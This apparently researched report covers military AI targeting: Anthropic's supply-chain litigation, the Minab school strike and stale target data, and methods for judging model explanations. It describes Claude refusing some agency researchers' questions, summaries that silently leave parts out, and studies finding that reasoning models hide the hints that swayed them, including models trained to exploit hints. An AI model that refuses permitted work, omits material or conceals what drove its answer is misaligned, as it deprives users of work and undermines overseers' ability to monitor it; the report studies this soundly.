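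On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge, Karen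 LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Courts seldom grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note critical of the ruling, gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) considers a rehearing likely. For now, an injunction blocks the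 first designation and the second remains in force. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two described in the California ruling.

The California record offers little support for the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. The Pentagon's own ban, not a decision by Anthropic, took Claude out of Maven. The concern about refusals is more substantial, because developers train models to refuse some requests and nobody can list all of them in advance. But that concern applies to any supplier's language model, and the best-documented refusals came from a commercial version at a health agency, not from the version built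 for government.

### When a tool refuses, disappears or changes

Language models that summarise reports and draft plans can refuse a task, unlike image detectors, which score every image. A staff can look for refusals by running its actual work through the model in an exercise, including requests about casualties, weapons and named individuals. The adviser should also look for answers that leave out part of the task, which are harder to spot than outright refusals. An officer in a hurry could assume a summary is complete when its section on air strikes is missing.

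Losing access to the tool is more dangerous for a headquarters that has cut its staff to suit it. The 20 or so people who did the work of 2,000 in the Maven exercises could not do it without the tool, so their commander would have to attack fewer targets or approve them with less checking. The commander should choose to attack fewer targets and record that decision before the operation. The staff should also rehearse without the tool for at least a day to find out how many buildings they can examine by hand.

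*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. A commander can't learn from these impressions of convenience and speed which model leaves fewer reports out of a summary, so the adviser still has to test the replacement on the division's own work.

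A new supplier may bring new restrictions. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms seem to allow a planning tool whose output an officer reviews. It is less clear whether approvals still count as human decisions if officers approve an entry on a target list every few seconds. A headquarters should get a written answer before it sets such a pace.

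### Certification, incident records and rapid adoption

CSET recommends making commanders responsible for keeping a tool within its limits. They should authorise it for a stated time, place and purpose, because a flexible tool is more likely to be misused when its use is undefined. Operators should train on its weaknesses, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role. CSET also recommends that units recertify regularly and share their performance figures with data scientists and testing experts. For example, a division that certified its analysts in open country in spring would have to recertify them before entering a town in winter.

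Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, who records flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, much as the services already record accidents. For the command-post tool, a useful record would give the version, the light and weather, the mark, what the analyst did and what turned out to be in the building. The officer should record correct marks too, because ten errors could mean a bad tool if it made 20 marks but a good one if it made 2,000.

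Such records would matter after a mistaken strike. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A commander who could produce test results for similar conditions would have a much better answer than one who had only the label.

The Pentagon's drive to adopt AI quickly makes this work harder. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The order removes restrictions that suppliers might have imposed because a model was unready, and leaves the armed forces to find those weaknesses themselves. Using several models reduces the danger of losing one but multiplies the testing. Testing three models 300 times in each of four conditions takes 3,600 trials, or 14,400 a year if each supplier issues a new version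 every three months. Michael says the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. If a staff needs two weeks to test a model that changes monthly, it will spend about half its time waiting or using a version it hasn't finished testing.

Rapid adoption does not prove that the Pentagon tests less. Frequent use can also produce more cases to learn from, but those cases help only if someone checks the model's output against what was there. A commander under pressure to use a new version immediately can still limit it to low-risk work, such as choosing where drones look, until the adviser has rerun the local tests.

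### A statement of limits for the command-post tool

The adviser can fit what the commander needs to know on one page. This example page uses the invented test results and assumes that the supplier's contract bars automatic strike orders.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.1 only. This page expires after 90 days, or at once if the model, the camera or the marking threshold changes. |
| Approved use | Choosing buildings for a drone or an analyst to examine. |
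| Where it works | Open country by day: finds 95% of command posts and wrongly marks 2% of civilian buildings. Towns by day: finds 80% and wrongly marks 12%. |
| Where it does not | Towns at night: misses half of all command posts. |
| Not adequately tested | Snow, smoke, cellars, and headquarters that do not use radio. Treat these as outside the envelope. |
| Analysts | Qualified on this version, with at least five minutes per mark. At twenty seconds per mark, more than four times as many false marks get through. |
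| Before a strike decision | More than four points, vehicles in an image less than two hours old, and support from a source outside the tool. |
| Supplier's restrictions | The tool may not issue strike orders automatically. The language model that writes its summaries may refuse a request or leave something out, so check each summary against the original reports. |
| Records | Report every mark and its outcome, every known miss and every refusal to the responsible AI officer the same day. |
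| If the tool is unavailable | Analysts search the imagery by hand. The division attacks fewer targets and checks each one as carefully as before. |

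## Checking the information the model is working from

A staff can follow every limit on that page and still get a wrong answer if the tool's input is wrong. At best, the 82% applies to the building as it was when the camera passed over. A developer could add the image's date as an input, but the model would learn to give old images less weight only if its training examples included old pictures of sites that had since changed.

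### How fusing feeds hides their age and origin

Old information is harder to spot when a tool combines many feeds, as Maven does. Suppose the tool that marked the two-storey building also uses a national target database. Its single symbol on the map then combines a drone image from nineteen hours ago, a radio intercept from the last hour and a database entry from 2017. The screen shows "updated 19:58", the time the newest item arrived, and an officer may assume the whole assessment is that recent.

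A single item can have several dates. A satellite takes a picture, an analyst decides what it shows, somebody enters that judgment in a database, and perhaps somebody checks years later that it still holds. If a programmer copies the entry into a new system, it may also get a new file date, which can make old information look new. A commander needs to know when the satellite took the picture and when anyone last confirmed the judgment.

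Fusion can also make one source look like several. Three reports may call the building a headquarters because their writers all looked it up in the same database. A language model that summarises the reports may write that multiple sources agree, and the staff may think they have the independent support the commander's rule requires.

How quickly information goes out of date depends on what it describes. A launcher can leave in minutes, while a building may keep the same use for decades, so it makes sense to check the launchers first. But rare changes add up over a long list. If a share r of sites changes use each year, the chance that a correct record is still correct after t years is

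(1 − r)ᵗ.

If records became wrong at an invented rate of 1% a year, a record left unchecked for ten years would have about a 90% chance of still being correct. A list of 1,000 such records would contain about 96 wrong ones, and nothing on the screen would show which they were.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles aimed at a naval compound in the southern city of Minab also struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school while it was in session. The compound belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The school building had once been part of the compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the compound.

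Satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. The New York Times (2026) compared images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that nearby watchtowers had disappeared, that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and that its walls were now blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

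Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg counts more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead. Foreign reporters could not easily check any of this at first. According to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026), the agency could not reach the site, and foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report.

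### What officials have confirmed

The US government has said very little on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process information quickly and that people make the final decisions on what to attack. He was describing the campaign as a whole and did not explain how the school became a target.

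There is nevertheless good evidence that the United States was responsible. Several news organisations, citing unnamed officials, have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, and NPR confirmed this separately. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

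The full investigation report remains unpublished. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a mid-October Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who say senior officials intend to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

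A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in one other strike. This legal finding does not settle how the school came to be on the target list. Almost all public information about that comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

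### How the old record survived

According to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, passed Central Command data that coded the school as a military target. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the Pentagon's mapping agency, and that officers at Central Command are supposed to check the data they receive. It adds that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on missiles and on other countries.

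At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

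The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence, the entrances and the play area had appeared. A newer photograph would have helped, but the old one should already have raised doubts. The judgment that the building was military was older than the picture, and the reviews failed to check it against the picture.

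CNN reported in July, citing three unnamed sources, that senior commanders had bypassed the system's alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Actualno's *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of the same report, adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied the account.

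As CNN described them, these alerts concerned the age of the records. They did not show that one of the buildings was a school, because that note was in the other system. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first. If so, many targets may have carried the same warning, which would have done little to help a hurried commander decide which to check.

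Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. That may explain why nobody caught the mistake in February, but not why the record had been wrong for years. Checking can also be fairly quick. At ten minutes per target, 20 analysts could compare 1,000 targets with current images in a little over eight hours, though doubtful cases would take longer.

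The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites ProPublica's finding that about 200 people once did this work and that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources listed the cuts among the causes. A larger team might have asked who was using the buildings around the base, but even ten people might not have reached this target among more than a thousand.

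### Human error, bad data or too much reliance on AI

Accounts from March mostly blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list the US military compiled over decades, and AI was used mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

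The 1999 American airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, gives some support to that view. The strike happened because the CIA, using outdated maps, had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. A staff can make this kind of mistake without a language model or a system like Maven.

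Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, because software can compare images and search far more public information than people can. This is plausible but depends on somebody asking for the comparison. By his own account, reviewers look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and send a target for comparison by computer vision if they notice something odd. A reviewer without older images would have had little reason to notice anything, so the software best suited to finding the new walls might never have run. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab.

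Others put more weight on the data and the site. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly aimed at the coordinates given. He thought the main problem was how close the school was to the base. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, accepts that targeting staffs had withered over two decades but told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

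Bloomberg's later investigation attributes a larger role to AI. According to Hindustan Times's account of it, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. People may have skipped a check because they believed the software had done it, which is a form of automation bias, but this does not mean that AI chose the school.

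These explanations are compatible. On the present evidence, the record was wrong long before Maven used it, several people missed chances to correct it, and misplaced confidence in the software probably made a last-minute correction less likely. The claim about over-reliance deserves more weight than the early denials because it comes from officials involved in an inquiry that had only just begun when the denials appeared. However, those officials are unnamed, and the published accounts do not say how many of the staff had this confidence in the software or whether anyone responsible for the Minab target did.

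### The data owner and the software supplier

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that the underlying data, and the task of finding gaps or mistakes in the intelligence, are not its responsibility. It also said that nothing shows its software caused the error. The first point is reasonable, though limited. A company that displays the DIA's records cannot be expected to know what each building in Iran is for, and it would be dangerous if a supplier could quietly change a target record.

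But a user at Central Command saw the record through Palantir's software. Palantir decides with its customer whether a target's date appears beside its name or three clicks away, and whether old records look different from new ones. If staff believed that Maven checked for stale intelligence, the headquarters, which trains its users, had the first duty to find out and correct them. But Palantir is in the best position to say what the software does not check.

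After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a source Bloomberg cites. The company could apparently have offered such a check earlier, though this does not show that its contract required one. The tools will have limits. Software that compares only the records it can reach would not have found a note in an unconnected system. A search of public maps and websites might have found the school, but an enemy could invent a school online to protect a headquarters. If a search finds a school at a target, the strike should therefore wait until somebody has checked the location, but the target should not be removed automatically.

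In Minab, the DIA supplied the record, Central Command had a duty to check it, and Palantir's software displayed it. Each organization could have assumed that another had confirmed what the building was. A contract can prevent this by naming who keeps each record correct, who checks it before use, and who makes sure the software shows how old the record is.

### What to require of every target record

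For the two-storey building, the staff could ask for a short evidence record like this one, with the invented database entry included:

| Evidence | Source | Collected | Last verified | Who must correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles outside | Division's drone | 01:00 today | Not since | Head of the drone section |
| Radio transmissions | Signals unit | 19:10 today | 19:30, but only to the street | Signals officer |
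| "Military building" | National target database | Satellite image, 2017 | 2019, from the same image | Named analyst at the agency |

The vehicles were at this building but may have left. The radio is recent but could be in another house. The database entry is specific but nine years old, and the 2019 review added no new evidence. None of the three is both recent and tied to this building, but a commander could not tell that from the single symbol marked "updated 19:58".

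"Last verified" should mean the date a named person compared the record with newer evidence and confirmed it. Opening the file or approving it again does not count. In his letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) writes that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst raised concerns. A validation date alone would have made that record look more reliable than it was.

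An alert about old data should be hard to dismiss but still allow urgent action. The software should take a target off the strike list when its data expires, and keep it off until somebody verifies it. If troops are under fire and there is no time to verify, a commander can override the alert for that one target by recording a reason and their name. The alert should stay attached to the target when it is passed to the people who carry out the strike. Nobody should be able to clear a thousand alerts with one approval. If there are too many to check at once, staff can start with the targets closest to homes, schools and clinics, and leave the others off the list until they have time.

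Every database also needs a named owner who must answer doubts about it. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for reviewing it afterwards. A headquarters should be able to answer both questions before a war. When an analyst doubts a target, it should be placed on hold in every system that lists it, and the owner should have a fixed time, perhaps two days, to resolve the doubt. When the staff finds an error, the owner should check other records of the same age and origin. CNN's sources said that Central Command had instead restricted what investigators learned from interviews about Minab to a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

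The supplier should state in writing what the software does not check, and the headquarters should put it where the analysts work. For the command-post tool, the statement might read: "This tool does not check whether a building has changed use. It does not read analysts' notes in other systems or search public websites. The time shown on a symbol is when its newest item arrived."

The false marks that the adviser inserts in an exercise can include 20 records known to be out of date, such as one listing a barracks that has become a clinic. If the tool flags none of them and the analysts approve 15, the commander learns that the staff is relying on a check for outdated records that neither the tool nor the analysts reliably make.

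## Judging the explanation a complex model gives

The evidence record for the two-storey building lists the images and intercepts behind the label, but it does not show how much each one counted towards the 82%. With the points score, an officer could read each item's contribution off the table. A neural network has no such table, so suppliers often add a **post-hoc explanation**, an account of a black-box model's output generated by a separate method or by the model itself. Rudin would avoid the problem by choosing an interpretable model, and Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers. A staff with a black-box tool may get explanations anyway, and has to decide how much to rely on them.

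**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. If the tool marked the building because of the vehicles outside but the explanation gives the aerial as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the building has an aerial and is a command post. A faithful explanation helps most when the prediction is wrong. An analyst who learns that the tool marked a clinic as a command post because of its ambulance radio can reject the mark.

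### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of the model's output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose the adviser holds everything about the building fixed except the aerial and the vehicles, then runs the tool on all four combinations. It gives 10% with neither, 30% with the aerial alone, 40% with the vehicles alone and 82% with both. How much the aerial adds depends on whether the vehicles are already there. The Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the adviser could add the features:

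| Order | Aerial adds | Vehicles add |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 52 points (30% to 82%) |
| Vehicles first | 42 points (40% to 82%) | 30 points (10% to 40%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 31 points | 41 points |

The two values add up to 72 points, the gap between 10% and 82%. Twenty features give more than a million combinations to run, so practical methods such as SHAP only approximate the values.

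For the marked building, the breakdown would show an officer that the largest share of the score comes from vehicles a drone photographed at one in the morning. It could also reveal a fault, for example if much of the score came from the type of camera.

But the officer might subtract the aerial's 31 points from 82 and conclude that the building would score 51% without it. The tool would give 40%, because the aerial matters more when there are vehicles outside. The software also needs a way to represent the building without an aerial. If it covers the aerial with a grey patch, the network may react to the patch, which was not in its training data. The values also measure how much a feature affects the score, not how strong it is as evidence, so an aerial on a clinic could get the same 31 points.

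### Heat maps and the sanity checks

A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with a large effect appear bright on the map. GradCAM does a similar calculation on the last image-processing layer of the network and produces broader patches.

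If the brightest area is on snow beside the building, the adviser has found a likely fault. A bright area on the roof is harder to interpret because the map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. The aerial, its shadow and a water pipe could all produce the same bright area.

A heat map can also look right when it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to detect this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look very different. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

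Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Some methods gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the maps now differed in which pixels counted for the label and which against it. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's outline shows through. Several of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

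An officer who sees the outline of a roof and aerial highlighted on the screen may be looking at little more than a tracing of the photograph. Later work disputed how far the sanity checks can rank saliency methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both checks to detectors, which are closer to a targeting tool than the classifiers in the original study. A supplier should run these checks on the detector and the map method it sells.

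Passing that test shows only that the map depends on the model, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with. The adviser can test the map more directly by covering the part of the image it marks brightest and checking whether the score falls further than when other patches of the same size are covered. If covering the aerial lowers the building's score from 82% to 45%, while covering patches of wall leaves it near 80%, the map is probably right that the aerial matters to the score.

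### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would alter the output, such as "without the aerial, the score would fall to 40%". The software searches for the smallest change that takes the score below the level needed for a mark. An officer can use this more easily than a list of shares because it identifies something to check. If the object on the roof turns out to be a washing line rather than an aerial, the building no longer qualifies for a mark.

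Several counterfactuals are usually true, but the screen may show only one. In this example the score would fall even further, to 30%, without the vehicles. An officer who reads only about the aerial may send the drone to photograph the roof and forget that the vehicles could have left hours ago. Some counterfactuals also describe changes that could not happen, such as a convoy vanishing while its tracks and shadows remain. All of them describe the tool's behaviour rather than the enemy's, so if the enemy took the aerial down, the score would drop even though the headquarters was still there.

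The software can instead show the training images that most resemble this building, with their labels. It finds them by comparing the numbers the network computes for the building with those it computes for the training images. If the five closest matches are all farmhouses in open country, the analyst learns that the training images include few buildings like this one. The analyst may also notice a label that looks wrong.

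The choice of matches can make the evidence for an identification look stronger than it is. If the screen shows only confirmed command posts, the analyst never sees the fire station that the network scored as almost identical. A headquarters should ask the supplier to show the closest civilian buildings beside the closest command posts.

### Cited sources

A language model can support a summary with references to reports. In a common design, a search program finds passages that seem relevant, the software adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with a reference after each claim. These references are the easiest kind of explanation to check because the evidence exists outside the model.

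Suppose a summary places a brigade headquarters in a school and cites a patrol report. The report is real, but a reader who opens it finds only that the patrol saw two officers outside the school, which does not support the claim. Several references may also share one source, as fused feeds can, and references do not show what the search missed.

An unfaithful citation can still be useful. The model may have produced the claim from its training and attached the closest matching report afterwards. If that report is recent and clearly supports the claim, the officer still has good evidence for it, but has learned little about how the model will behave next time.

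### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but the text does not show the calculation behind each word. A planning officer can check the reasoning for mistakes, such as a false assumption that a bridge will carry tanks, but will find it harder to tell whether the stated reasons led to the model's plan.

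An evaluator can test whether a model relied on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, then checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not need the written steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews experiments in which models still reached the correct answer after such changes. It also reports an objection from Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argue that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

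Another test plants a hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

Anthropic used this test in a 2025 study. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Anthropic also trained models in a setting that rewarded following hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

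Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a higher rate for the same DeepSeek model, which described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The gap between 39% and 59% suggests that the result depends heavily on which hints researchers use and how they score the answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, but Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, including some released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The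 exact figures are uncertain, because three methods of scoring the same answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that encouraged agreement with the user 53.9% of the time. A staff could easily include the second kind by accident. If a planner writes "the commander expects the attack from the east" and asks for an assessment, the model may agree with the commander but cite roads and river crossings as its reasons.

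In a keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Part of the gap may arise simply because a long text has more room than a short answer for a matching word. Either way, an officer who sees only the answer misses much of the available warning, so a headquarters should ask for a tool that also displays the reasoning.

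These experiments use artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without them. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. A planner can test for this by asking whether the northern route is faster than the southern one, then whether the southern is faster than the northern. If the model answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments is wrong. Reasoning models did better than others in the study but were not entirely faithful.

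Researchers disagree about how much this matters for oversight. Young warns that reading the reasoning can give a false sense of security. He also cites Bowen Baker and colleagues, who argue that the reasoning can be informative even when it does not match the model's internal calculation. On this evidence, a headquarters' staff should investigate if the reasoning contains a false assumption or a reference to what the commander wants to hear. The staff learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, because models often leave out what influenced them. None of the 2026 results come from the models now used in Maven, so the adviser has to plant hints in the headquarters' own tool to find out how often it mentions them.

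### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps a commander only if it leads to better decisions. Explanations seemed to improve decisions in early experiments, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together about 75%. The explanations helped mostly by getting people to agree with the more accurate AI, which would have done better alone.

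Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted phrases, and for the test questions, a short written argument. About 100 people completed each version.

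On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation did not change this significantly (88%), and it brought no significant gain on the other two tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, people did better with explanations even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

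Explanations can leave analysts' average accuracy unchanged and still make the result worse for targeting. Suppose analysts review 100 marks, of which 80 are correct. They accept 70 correct marks and 6 false ones without explanations, and 74 correct and 10 false with them. They make 84 correct decisions in both cases, but with explanations four more civilian buildings pass the check.

One reason may be how participants used the highlights. In a sample of their comments, 29 people described using them to read faster, and 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. An analyst with twenty seconds per mark also has a strong incentive to use highlights to read faster. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but were not significantly more accurate overall.

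*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the largest recent review of such experiments, combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers and reached a similar result. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no advice, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations. If analysts' scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations raises them by less than one point.

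Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was largest in the studies with the weakest methods and fell to 0.05 in those with a low risk of bias, where it was no longer statistically significant. The gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The review therefore gives a buyer no reason to prefer one kind of explanation everywhere.

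The average also includes cases where explanations helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people could not already see. The paper recommends first watching people do the task without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For example, an analyst can already see the aerial in a photograph, so highlighting it adds little, but the analyst may not know that the nearest match in the training data was a fire station.

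Jeff Druce of the defence contractor Charles River Analytics reported a better result in an interview in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025). His team tested software that explains an AI agent's choices, using scenarios in which the agent did well in some situations and badly in others. People who saw explanations understood the agent better, deployed it more effectively and trusted it more. That is close to what a commander needs, but the interview gives no sample size or effect size, and Druce was describing his own team's product. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a paper on experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Explanations also made these participants less likely to reject AI advice, which is an improvement only when the advice is right.

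Most of this research does not cover planning. Haag included only tasks with right or wrong answers, and excluded studies that gave explanations only after the task, to teach. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test how people learn from working with AI. Explanations might help more in training, when analysts can compare them with the true answers, than during an operation.

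### DARPA's explainable-AI programme

The largest military effort to answer these questions was DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the programme's aim as creating AI systems that users could understand and "appropriately trust". Eleven teams built models and explanation methods, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The intended users included operators who control autonomous machines and analysts who receive recommendations from software.

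About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, most of them online without supervision. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the official who took over the programme in 2019, lists the main findings. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and those that took too much effort to interpret could hinder it. Letting users correct a system with advice raised their trust more than explanations alone did.

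Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This conflicts with what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks. The programme covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, and Turek gives no figures for this finding, so it is hard to tell how widely it applies. The results may differ because some explanations, such as a heat map centred on the wrong object, reveal an error, while others only give reasons for the AI's answer.

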